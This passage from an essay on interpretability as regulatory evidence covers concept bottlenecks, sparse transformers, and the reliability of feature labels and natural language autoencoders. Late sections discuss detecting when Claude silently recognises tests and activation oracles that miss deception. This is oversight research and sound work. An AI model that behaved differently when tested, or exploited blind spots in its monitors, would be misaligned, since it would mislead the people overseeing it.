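METR's view is compatible with Bowman's remark about scary capabilities, because causing a catastrophe without anyone stopping it is harder than doing something alarming when nobody is watching. But METR, as an outside reviewer, found the low rating believable because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of evidence about their aims. Limited capability will be a weaker reason for confidence as models improve. Developers will then need good evidence about what is happening inside the models more than they do now, and Grosse's sketch was meant to address that need.

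### Whether anyone has to provide this evidence

The main laws and company policies allow developers to use interpretability evidence but don't specifically require it. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing. The Act doesn't mention work on internal features, though regulators could conceivably expect some if it became standard practice. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but largely lets them choose their methods.

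That is close to what Amodei recommended. He thought it was too early to make companies scan their models, because it wasn't clear what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model. Outsiders could then compare companies, although a company that used little interpretability would only have to disclose that.

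Company policies have gone a little further, mostly in tentative language. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested that its ASL-4 measures might require interpretability methods to show that a model was unlikely to behave catastrophically. A later version listed alignment training, evaluations and progress in interpretability among the things the company might need for a safety case. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that Google DeepMind's framework asks for a "safety case with red team validation" at one level of risk. That wording leaves open what evidence the case should contain.

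In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint from the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the third version of Anthropic's policy drops the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it cannot give enough assurance of safety. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

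## What accuracy the requirement costs

A rule that decisions must rest on nameable features would be easy to accept if the models that met it made no more mistakes than other models. This is plausible for loans and bail because, as Rudin points out, many models can fit noisy data with equal accuracy, and some of them are simple. Her argument offers less support for images and text, where researchers have measured the effect on accuracy more directly by building similar models with and without the restriction.

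### Deciding from named concepts alone

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. In the version tested in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020), a function *g* turns an input *x*, such as an X-ray, into a list of concept values. A second function *f* turns that list into a prediction, so the whole model is *f*(*g*(*x*)). Because *f* receives only the list, anything *g* leaves out cannot affect the prediction. A radiologist who disagrees with the model about a bone spur can change that value and see the new prediction.

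Training needs examples that people have labelled with both the right answer and the right concepts. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of doing it. The independent version learns the two steps separately, with *f* learning from the true concept labels. In the sequential version, *f* learns from the values that *g* predicts, so it can adjust to *g*'s mistakes. The joint version learns both steps at once by minimising

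error in the answer + λ × error in the concepts.

A small λ lets the model bend the concepts to get better answers.

The first task was to grade arthritis severity in knee X-rays on a four-level scale, using ten concepts such as joint space narrowing and bone spurs. The second was to identify 200 bird species from photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. The knee errors below are root mean square errors, measured in grades.

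| Model | Knee error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent bottleneck | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint bottleneck | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Standard network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Standard network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

On the knee task, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and it needed many fewer training examples to match the standard network. On the bird task, the independent and sequential versions made over a third more mistakes than the standard network. The joint version closed most of that gap, but its training could change the concepts, so their values can carry information that their names don't describe.

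The network in the last row learned to predict the concepts as a side task but computed its answer directly from the image, and it was the most accurate of all on birds. Learning the concepts therefore seems to have improved accuracy, and the loss seems to come from restricting a model to those concepts alone. A developer could show users this network's concepts beside its answer, but the answer wouldn't rest on them.

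The knee result is less surprising given that radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. The list therefore contains nearly everything a model needs to reproduce the grade. Bird species are not assigned from the listed attributes in this way, and the attributes were also recorded crudely. If more than half the photos of crows showed black wings, the researchers recorded black wings for every crow.

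People can correct a bottleneck's concept values, an advantage these error rates don't reflect. When Koh and colleagues replaced some of the mistaken values with the right ones, the bottlenecks became substantially more accurate than the standard network. But the corrections came from the dataset's labels, and a busy radiologist will not always supply the right value.

*Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) explains that the loss generally arises because the chosen concepts limit how accurate the model can be. If the list for identifying a cat contains only whiskers and a tail, the second step cannot learn to tell a cat from a fox. Some developers avoid this limit by adding a side channel for unnamed information, as Guide Labs did with Steerling-8B. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a method without a side channel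 that trains the second step to imitate an opaque model, which helps narrow the accuracy gap.

Other recent versions have also gained accuracy. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports better bird identification than earlier bottlenecks, with a smaller gain on photos of other animals, but still treats an opaque model's accuracy as the most a bottleneck could reach. *AnyBottle* (2026) reports bottlenecks that match or exceed the opaque models they learned from across six image datasets, using far fewer concepts than rival methods. The method finds the concepts itself, without hand labelling, and adds more where they are needed for accuracy. The concepts were at least as consistent as those of rival methods, but a consistent concept can still lack a correct name. The results therefore show that a short list of features can be enough for these tasks, but they don't show that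 a list people would have written is enough.

### When a rule-maker chooses the concepts

A law or an insurer's compliance department would be more likely to prescribe the concepts than to let a method find them. Kenny and Shah (2024), in *Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability*, tested how much accuracy this would lose in deciding who is to blame for a car accident. A global insurance company gave them 150,000 written accounts of accidents, each with the share of the blame assigned to the insured driver. They sorted the accounts into "not liable", "split liability" and "liable", and kept 14,000 of each.

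The researchers started with BERT, an older language model, which they used to classify text. An expert defined eight concepts, and two outside firms marked passages expressing them in 2,000 other accounts. For each concept, the model averages the marked passages into a prototype, compares it with every sentence of a new account, and keeps the highest similarity score. The expert also fixed the direction of each concept's effect, so that "insured vehicle liable" could only count towards "liable".

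The accuracy of the version they preferred fell from 68.68% to 60.75%. On a public set of beer reviews, the same approach reduced accuracy from 84.16% to 77.41%. The average loss, 7.34 percentage points, is the study's main result.

That figure combines two restrictions, and the other versions in the study help separate them. The last column of the table shows how often the model's strongest match for a marked sentence was the concept people had assigned to it.

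| Version (insurance data) | Accuracy | Right concept ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Original black box | 68.68% | |
| Learns its own prototypes, reads sentences in context | 69.01% | 12% |
| Required concepts, reads sentences in context | 66.28% | 20% |
| Learns its own prototypes, reads each sentence alone | 63.29% | 7% |
| Required concepts, reads each sentence alone | 60.75% | 46% |

A model that compared sentences with prototypes it had learned lost no accuracy. Requiring the human concepts lowered accuracy by two to three points, however the model processed the text. The rest of the loss came from making it process each sentence in isolation, which Kenny and Shah favoured because the model then matched the concepts much better. An insurer could choose a fairly accurate model whose concept labels were usually wrong, or a less accurate one whose labels were right nearly half the time.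 The two labelling firms agreed on only 61% of the labels even by a loose standard, so some of the model's labelling errors probably reflect vague concepts.

The concepts were also very broad. Four of the eight are about whether one of the two vehicles was liable, and the other four are about whether a driver took defensive action. A driver who hears that she is liable because her account matched "insured vehicle liable" learns almost nothing. Kenny and Shah chose these concepts over narrower ones, like running a red light, because they expected them to apply to more accidents. A regulator would probably want the narrower kind, but the study doesn't measure how much accuracy a model would lose if it had to use them.

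Eight of the company's claims adjusters then tried the model. Each judged eight accounts, four with the model's prediction and its most important sentence highlighted, and four without help. They took 110 seconds on average with help and 123 without, and rated their confidence at 6.5 and 6.4 out of 7. Five adjusters became faster and three slower. Kenny and Shah report a statistically significant difference between those two groups, but they formed the groups by whether people sped up, so a difference was almost bound to appear.

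Nobody in the pilot used the black box, so the pilot can't show whether the concepts helped or whether any prediction would have saved the same time. The adjusters made only one mistake in total, which is too few to tell whether a less accurate model leads people into more errors.

### Simple credit scores and simple summaries

Credit scoring gives a cleaner measurement, because the inputs already have names. In *Unpacking the Black Box*, Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021) used the files of about 300,000 people who had opened a credit card in 2012, with 518 variables per file, to predict who would default within two years. Boosted trees, the most accurate method overall, had an AUC of 0.867, compared with 0.863 for logistic regression on the same variables. Logistic regression's mean squared error was about 2% higher.

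A lender could therefore use an additive formula with named inputs and lose almost no accuracy. But few people could follow a formula with 518 terms, one of which is "Missing: Balance of most recent, open, premium bankcard trade in 12 months". When Blattner and colleagues limited the lender to a linear formula with five variables, its error was 18% higher than that of the boosted trees. It also did worse than a model that used only a commercial credit score. "Credit score" is a familiar name, but it doesn't tell an applicant which parts of her file mattered.

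The same paper analyzes when a regulator should require a simple model. It assumes that the regulator and the lender want somewhat different scores. For example, the lender wants the most accurate predictions, while the regulator also wants a smaller gap between minority applicants and others. The regulator can't take in all of a complex model. It can either allow only simple formulas, which it controls completely, or allow any model but dictate what a simple summary of that model must look like. The summary is the linear formula on a few chosen variables that best approximates the model's scores.

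Under the second option, the lender replaces the summarised part of its preferred score with the part the regulator dictates, and keeps everything else. What it keeps is the unnamed remainder, the part of the model's behaviour that its named features don't account for. Write *L* for the lender's preferred score, *R* for the regulator's, and *s* for any simple formula. The regulator does better by allowing complex models if

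min E[(*L* − *R* − *s*)²] < min E[(*R* − *s*)²],

where E is the average over applicants and each side uses the formula *s* that makes it smallest. The left side is the disagreement that remains after the regulator has corrected the summary. The right side is the accuracy lost by squeezing the regulator's ideal score into a simple formula. Complexity is worth allowing when the disagreement is easier to describe than the ideal score.

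Suppose a lender and its regulator disagree only about how heavily to penalise a short credit history. The regulator can fully correct this with one number, so banning complex models would reduce accuracy for no benefit. If the lender's model instead disadvantaged one group through hundreds of small effects, a short summary would miss most of them, and a simple formula might be safer.

Blattner and colleagues also show that the regulator should summarise the model using the variables that best reveal the disagreement, even if others give a better overall picture of the model. They tested this on the credit files, approving everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying:

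| Lender's model | Gap in approval rates (percentage points) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Any model, no oversight | 4.55 | 0.0934 |
| Five-variable formula | 1.79 | 0.1103 |
| Any model, with a general five-variable summary | 0.87 | 0.1025 |
| Any model, with a summary aimed at group differences | 0.04 | 0.1031 |

The complex models with a controlled summary were both fairer by this measure and more accurate than the five-variable formula. They also did better in a second test, in which the regulator was worried about defaults in a recession.

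This is good evidence against requiring very short formulas. It is weaker evidence against readable models in general, because the comparison leaves out the 518-variable logistic regression, which was almost as accurate as the trees and which an analyst could read term by term. The theory also assumes that the regulator knows the data well enough to work out its own ideal score. It includes only the chance that an applicant like Anna will repay and her group membership, and places no value on her understanding why she was refused, so the result does not affect Vredenburgh's argument from self-advocacy.

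### Language models built to be readable

The strictest version of the requirement, a network people can follow connection by connection, also reduces accuracy the most. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit therefore connects to only a few others, so it is much easier to trace how information moves.

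The researchers chose 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether quoted text should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as many units as they could while the model still performed well, fixing each removed unit at its average value. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary, "dense" models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One unit detects an opening mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later step copies the type to the end of the text.

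Their account of another circuit passed a harder test. The model estimated how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal over all the text so far, so the researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. The prediction was correct, and very long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability. A good name should make this kind of prediction about new cases possible.

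Gao and colleagues' sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Making a model of a given size sparser made it easier to interpret but worse at predicting code. Larger models improved on both counts, but the team found it hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. People also had to spend about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely. The team considers it infeasible to build the most capable models this way. They suggest using a sparse model to study a narrow but important behaviour of a dense one, such as deception. The findings could contribute to a safety case.

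Later work has mostly looked for designs that lose less accuracy or for ways to interpret more of a model. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the single nonzero weights in sparse models, far more than in dense ones. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) describes a model as large as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, whose features are part of its own calculation, at what the paper calls "a modest interpretability tax". GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so this is a proof of concept.

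Steerling-8B, the Guide Labs model with more than 33,000 named concepts, is much larger. It averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged about 58%. The gap was wider on some tests, such as MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where Steerling scored 46.4% and Meta's LLaMA 3 8B scored 65.4%. The other models were trained with more computing power and on different data, so the gap can't be attributed to the concepts alone. Madsen and colleagues isolated the effect of the concepts better by training smaller models with and without them. The models with concepts did slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale. The comparisons between the smallest models are distorted, because in a model with ten million parameters the parts that handle concepts make up about 89% of the total.

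Steerling also keeps its accuracy partly by using unnamed features. Besides the side channel, it has about three times as many unnamed learned concepts as named ones. Madsen and colleagues report that concepts account for 88% of the total size of the contributions to its output, but that includes the unnamed concepts. They also tried removing the side channel in a smaller model, and kept it because the loss of capability was too large. The small loss of accuracy they report is therefore for a model in which only part of the calculation is named. A model that could use only the 33,000 named concepts would presumably do worse.

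### Pain that the standard grade misses

Most of these experiments score models against answers that people supplied. Koh and colleagues' knee model, for example, only had to reproduce the radiologists' grade. If the grade overlooks something, that kind of test can't reveal the loss.

Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays receive the same grade. According to Stanford's AI institute, HAI, this led some people to suspect causes outside the knee, such as stress. A team from Stanford, Harvard, the University of Chicago and Berkeley investigated by training a neural network to predict patients' own pain scores from their X-rays. They used data from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, as Koh and colleagues had. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research*, a review of the field, reports that the team trained the network on X-rays from 2,877 people,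 validated it on X-rays from another 1,295, and also trained it to predict 19 features that radiologists look for.

The team measured the average difference in pain between Black patients and others, then calculated how much of it the severity of the arthritis accounted for. Severity accounted for 9% of the difference when measured by the standard grade (95% confidence interval 3% to 16%) and 43% when measured by the network's score, or 4.7 times as much (3.2 to 11.8 times). The results were similar for patients with lower incomes or less education. *Assessing Pain Research*, another review, adds that the network predicted reported pain 61% better than traditional measures.

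So even with the same kind of X-ray, whether requiring named concepts reduces accuracy depends on what is being predicted. A bottleneck loses no accuracy when it predicts the grade, because the grade is a summary of the named concepts. But when the task is to predict what patients feel, that summary misses much of what the network found. A bottleneck limited to the radiologists' concepts might recover some of the difference by weighting them differently from the grade, but it couldn't use anything their list omits.

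The loss of accuracy would also affect some patients more than others. Doctors consider how severe a patient's condition is when they decide who should have treatments such as a knee replacement. If a rule allowed only the familiar concepts, the patients whose pain those concepts don't account for would lose the most, and they are disproportionately Black or poor. This complicates the argument that requiring features to be named protects people from discrimination.

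Because the features behind the score have no names, a doctor still can't look at an X-ray and check whether a high score reflects damage to the knee or something else in the image that is more common among patients in pain. Networks trained only on non-minority patients also did worse than networks trained on equally large but more diverse groups. A hospital adopting such a score would need to test it on its own patients, much as London proposes.

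### Finding and teaching new signs

A feature may lack a name only because nobody has looked for one. Predicting a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the layer at the back of the eye, is a convenient test because the right answer is known. Eye doctors ordinarily can't do it, but in 2018 researchers at Google trained a network that could, with an AUC of 0.97.

A team at the University of British Columbia later tried to find out what such networks use. They trained their own network, studied images that highlighted the regions it relied on, and wrote down 14 possible differences between men's and women's eyes. Nine held up on a second set of photos, and five of those held up on a third. For example, men's eyes had longer and more branched blood vessels on average, and a darker area around the optic nerve. The team then taught the signs to 26 ophthalmologists. They had done no better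 than chance before the training, and they improved significantly after it.

Doctors have no practical need to guess a patient's sex from the retina, but the method could be useful for diseases. If radiologists could learn to see what the knee network relies on, they could add it to a bottleneck's list of concepts. Part of the accuracy lost to a naming requirement may therefore be temporary. The retina work also shows that the first explanation people think of is often wrong, since only five of the 14 candidate explanations held up.

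Chess provides an example with more complicated concepts. The AlphaZero study, which came mostly from Google DeepMind, looked for patterns in the program's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. The researchers kept a pattern only if another version of the program could learn from examples of it and the pattern was hard to express in terms of the activity that human games produced. They then gave four grandmasters puzzles illustrating the concepts, showed them AlphaZero's solutions, and tested them on new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

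Some of that improvement could have come from practice, because there were only four players and no comparison group who practised without the lessons. The players also learned from examples of good moves, without a short description of each idea, so the concepts were teachable without being nameable in the sense used here. That might satisfy a hospital, which could train its radiologists in the same way, but a lender couldn't train its applicants like this.

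Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want to create words for such concepts. They argue that a useful new word should be general enough to apply in many situations but specific enough to carry precise information. As a demonstration, they added invented words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent those words. One new word let them control the length of the model's answers, and another made the answers more varied.

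These two ideas already had ordinary names, so the experiment shows that a new word can give people a way to control a model's behaviour, but it doesn't yet show that the word can teach them something they didn't understand. The model's response to a word also doesn't prove that people understand it. If people who had learned the word passed the prediction test for nameability, a regulator could accept the word for trained users even though the public wouldn't understand it.

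### How the cost depends on the task

For ordinary credit and medical records, requiring named inputs and a formula an expert can inspect sacrifices almost no accuracy. The loss becomes substantial if the whole formula must be short enough for an applicant to take in. For these tasks, the sensible compromise is usually a longer readable model with a short explanation of each decision, although this brings the ambiguities that arose with Anna's notice.

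For images, a bottleneck should do well when experts define the right answer by signs they can already name. When the answer is a fact about the world, such as a bird's species or a patient's pain, the loss of accuracy depends on how complete the experts' list is, and it could be large where their understanding is poor. Text falls somewhere between these cases. In the insurance study, prescribed concepts lowered accuracy by a few points, and by more if the labels had to be reasonably reliable, but the study used one small language model and a rough list.

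With current methods, making every connection in a general-purpose language model possible for people to follow reduces accuracy too much to be practical. Naming only some features reduces it much less, but only because the model can still use the unnamed ones.

A regulator could estimate the requirement's effect on accuracy for a particular task by asking the developer to build the model with and without the requirement and score both versions against an outcome that doesn't depend on the named concepts. For knees, that outcome would be the patient's pain or later need for surgery rather than the radiologist's grade.

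## Whether the names given to internal features are correct

Naming a model's features helps a regulator only if the names are right. Anyone can look up what an input such as income means, but someone has to guess a name for a pattern inside a neural network from examples and then check it. A large network can have millions of these features, so researchers mostly use language models for both the guessing and the checking.

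### Testing when a feature is active

In the usual test, a language model reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label. Another model, or the same one in a fresh context, gets only the label and some new passages, and predicts which activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions or, in older work, the correlation between predicted and actual activity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) uses a common version with ten passages that activate the feature and ten that don't, so random guessing scores 0.5.

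A good score on such a balanced test can mislead, because most features are rarely active. Suppose a feature is active in one passage in 1,000, and someone using its label correctly classifies 90% of the passages that activate it and 90% of those that don't. Out of 100,000 passages, they would pick 90 of the 100 that activate the feature but also 9,990 that don't, so fewer than 1% of their picks would be right.

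A label's score also depends on which passages are used to test it. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) rescored its labels using only randomly chosen text, leaving out the passages that activated each feature most. The scores fell considerably, although the features still scored higher than those from simpler methods. A label may therefore fit the passages that activate a feature most strongly but not those that activate it more weakly.

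### Testing what a feature does

A label can correctly predict when a feature is active and still mislead people about the feature's effect on the output. Suppose Anna's lender uses a neural network that reads bank transactions, and one of its features is active for people who pay betting companies. A language model labels the feature "gambling", and the label correctly predicts the feature's activity for 19 of 20 new applicants. The lender tells Anna that gambling counted against her. But when an engineer sets the feature to zero and reruns the model, Anna's predicted risk of default rises from 12% to 15%, so the lender gave her a false reason. Later layers had been using the feature to give less weight to irregular deposits, which are often winnings and would otherwise look like unstable income.

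In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) labelled one feature of a small language model "AI self-disclaimer", based on the passages that activated it most. Without intervention, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained a disclaimer. Strengthening the feature a lot removed the disclaimers altogether, and strengthening it moderately replaced them with answers in the voice of a contemplative philosopher. Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, but a second model switched more cleanly, from disclaimers to a collective "we".

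Interventions also need careful interpretation. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that removing a feature tests whether a behaviour depends on it under the tested conditions, while adding it tests whether it can produce the behaviour in some context. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that removing a single feature rarely changed a behaviour, even one the researchers knew was tied to it, so they strengthened and weakened features instead. A mistake in the set-up can also hide an effect. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test in which the code pushed a feature the wrong way and measured an effect of exactly zero.

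### The neurons of GPT-2

The first large attempt at automatic labelling was OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in 2023. GPT-4 wrote labels for all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2 and then predicted each neuron's activity from its label. The vast majority of labels scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons had labels that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI found most of those neurons uninteresting. The company also warned that the labels didn't cover the neurons' downstream effects. A neuron active at full stops, for example, might help the model capitalise the next word or keep count of sentences.

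Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, gave the best of these labels a stricter test. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons (by their count, 0.6% of the total) whose labels had scored at least 0.8. For each label, they collected sentences that fitted it and sentences that activated the neuron. Only 64% of the sentences that fitted the label activated the neuron, and the label covered only 50% of those that did activate it. A neuron labelled "days of the week" stayed inactive on a sentence about Thursday but was active on one about Philadelphia. Within this group, labels with higher original scores did no better on the new test.

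The original test used five passages that strongly activated the neuron and five random ones, so some errors were nearly impossible to catch. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The test can reveal the mistake only if at least one of the five random passages mentions 2001. If one passage in 1,000 does, the chance of that is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. A label that is wrong about half of what it covers would therefore almost always get a perfect score.

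Huang and colleagues then tested whether neurons affect a model's answers in the way their labels suggest. For example, a model that reads "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers ran several tasks like this on groups of neurons. On most tasks, neurons chosen by label affected the answer about as much as randomly chosen ones. Neurons chosen by measuring their activity on the relevant words had much larger effects, so the labels had failed to identify useful neurons that were there to be found.

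Part of the trouble came from labeling neurons, because there may be no short label that fits a neuron responding to several unrelated things. Sparse autoencoders are meant to avoid this problem.

### Well-scored labels in networks that have learned nothing

Autoencoder features do get better scores, but so do features from untrained networks. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. To score a label, they marked words in a passage and asked a language model whether those words activated the feature. In the larger models, labels for the random copies scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores were close to chance when the researchers kept the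 trained weights but fed the model fresh noise in place of each word, so the test does detect some bad labels.

Many of the labels for random networks were probably correct. Even a random network passes on some information about which word it has received. If a feature responds to "river", then "river" is an accurate label, although the network can do nothing useful with the word. A good score is therefore not evidence that a feature reflects anything the model has learned. Heap and colleagues found a difference that the scores did not reflect. In trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, while in random networks they still responded to only one or a few.

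### Practical tasks and traced circuits

Features can also be judged by whether they help with a practical task. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to detect harmful intent in kinds of prompts that were not in their detectors' training data. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than simple baselines. This was one of several disappointing results that led the team to give sparse autoencoders lower priority in 2025. The detectors used the features' activity directly, so better labels would not have helped.

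Anthropic had more success with circuit tracing, which links features into a diagram of the steps behind one answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labelled "Texas" became active before the model answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced it with one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The answer changed as expected from the label, which is much better evidence that the label is correct than being able to predict when the feature is active.

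The researchers report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They judged for themselves what counted as satisfying, and the prompts were not a random sample of what people ask Claude, so the figure doesn't mean that they understood a quarter of the model's behaviour.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the diagrams describe a replacement model, which Anthropic trained to imitate Claude with more readable parts. Two models can reach the same answers in different ways. The Sacramento test partly addresses this because the researchers read the answer from Claude itself, but the features they swapped still belonged to the replacement model. Each diagram also took a lot of human work, so nobody could check every prompt to a widely used model this way.

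### Better labels

Newer methods test a label as part of writing it. *SAGE* (2025) uses several language-model agents, which start with four possible explanations of a feature and design tests to choose between them. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write labels, using the feature's activity as feedback. For each candidate label, another model writes passages that fit it. Further training uses the labels whose passages activate the feature as good examples, and plausible labels whose passages fail to activate it as bad examples.

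In one case, the existing label, "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions", was much too broad, though not exactly false. A passage written to fit it did not activate the feature. The new method's label mentioned the programming language Dart, and a passage about Dart activated the feature more strongly than anything previously recorded for it.

He and colleagues compared labels for features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model. The first column of scores measures whether another language model, standing in for people, can use a label to write text that activates the feature. The input score measures how well the label identifies text that activates the feature, and the output score measures how well it describes the feature's effect on what Gemma writes.

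| Source of the labels | Writing text that activates the feature | Input score | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0 | 62.7 | 62.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40.0 | 71.3 | 63.3 |
| GPT-5 | 38.9 | 77.0 | 63.3 |
| SAEExplainer | 46.1 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Using a stronger model to write labels from examples greatly improved the first two scores but barely improved the output score. We'd expect this if the examples show when a feature is active but contain little information about what it does. The new method improved the output score too, but not in every case. In one layer of a larger Gemma model, every method's output score was 40 or lower.

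A wrong label can also look harmless. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes a feature labelled "references to coffee" that actually tracked the letters "coff". Other features with the same label, in different layers of the model, differed in when they were active and what they did. An engineer who searched a database for "coffee" could not tell these features apart by their labels.

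### Models that describe internal activity in words

Some researchers train a model to describe a network's internal activity in sentences instead of listing features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such a system at Anthropic from two adapted copies of the model under study. The first copy receives the activity at one point in a text and writes a description. The second produces a reconstruction of the activity from that description alone. Training favours descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. In three Claude models, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in one layer's activity.

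These descriptions have led to useful discoveries. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly described the user as really a Russian speaker, so the researchers looked for and found training examples that paired a translated question with an untranslated answer. In another test, the descriptions suggested that the model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and converted the edited description back into the model's internal activity, which changed the rhyme about half the time.

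The descriptions are much less reliable about details than about themes. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* reports that, in Anthropic's system, claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, claims about a named person or thing 28%, and claims about finer details 24%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims didn't fall with training. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes, and trusting a claim more if it recurs over several neighbouring words. But researchers can only check claims about the text the model was reading, because they have no similar record of what it was planning or believed.

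Šekrst and Geld object that closely reconstructing a pattern of activity from a description shows only that the description identifies the pattern. A licence plate identifies a car without explaining how the engine works. An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* supports this objection. The experimenters trained two systems on a small open model, one starting from sensible descriptions and the other from deliberately false ones. The first system's reconstructions captured 70% of the variation and the second's captured 68%, although 99.3% of the second system's claims were implausible.

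One likely reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may be most of what the second copy needs. Only 7.6% of the claims from the system with the sensible start were plausible, so it was far less reliable than Anthropic's system. The experiment is strong evidence against trusting the reconstruction score, but weaker evidence against Anthropic's descriptions.

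The objection matters most for safety claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the descriptions to detect when Claude recognised a test without mentioning it. They found such recognition more often in tests than in ordinary use, and less often when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld reply that a pattern tracking only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way. They also worry about how the method is publicised. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, describes it as turning Claude's thoughts into text. A regulator who took that literally might treat a description as a confession, or the lack of one as proof of innocence.

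An activation oracle is a related tool that answers questions about another model's internal activity. It may do this by working out what the surrounding text probably was, which *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) calls text inversion. Its answer then reveals little that a reader of the text couldn't guess. An oracle can also fail to report a concept that is present, according to *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), so it could answer "no deception" when deception is present.

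### When the features themselves are wrong

A better label cannot help if the autoencoder has divided the network's activity into the wrong pieces. Barez and colleagues list several ways this happens. An autoencoder may learn the same feature twice, split one concept across many features, or find different features when retrained from a new random start. One feature may also absorb part of another. For example, a "dog" feature may not activate on "poodle" because a separate feature already covers poodles. People would expect the "dog" label to include poodles and might not notice the gap.

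Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders on artificial data built from 3,200 known features, mixing about 20 at a time into lists of 100 numbers. When some features were much more common than others, as in real networks, four leading designs reconstructed about 71% of the variation in the data. But three of the designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth recovered 43%, mostly the common ones in each case. This supports Goldowsky-Dill's worry that engineers would struggle to find the rarely active features in Grosse's sketch.

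Korznikov and colleagues also compared ordinary autoencoders with partly random versions. In some, they fixed each feature's direction at or near a random starting point, and in another, they fixed at random which inputs each feature responds to. On a real language model, the partly random versions had a label score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the ordinary ones. On a test of whether editing features changes specific facts in the model's output, the partly random versions scored 0.73 and the ordinary ones 0.72.

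So even a test with interventions may fail to distinguish features that an autoencoder has discovered from ones it was largely given at random. The comparison is a little weaker than it sounds, because the "near random" versions could still turn each direction by up to 37 degrees and must have learned something. But a high score alone doesn't show that an autoencoder has discovered its features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise finds that autoencoders with similar scores don't reliably find the same features.

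Features can also matter in combination. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen studied the "AI self-disclaimer" feature together with two others, labelled "philosophy-of-mind" and "wonder/cosmos". Suppressing any one of them left the model's recipes and tyre-changing instructions intact, but suppressing all three often replaced the content with placeholder text. Random changes of the same size rarely did this. Nothing in the three labels suggested that the features jointly helped the model write content such as a soup recipe.

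Changing the network may help more than changing the labels. In *Sparse Transformer*, neuron labels scored 0.866 in a model designed to keep few neurons active, compared with 0.605 in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. But a developer would have to build the model this way from the start, as with OpenAI's sparse models.

### How much behaviour the labelled features explain

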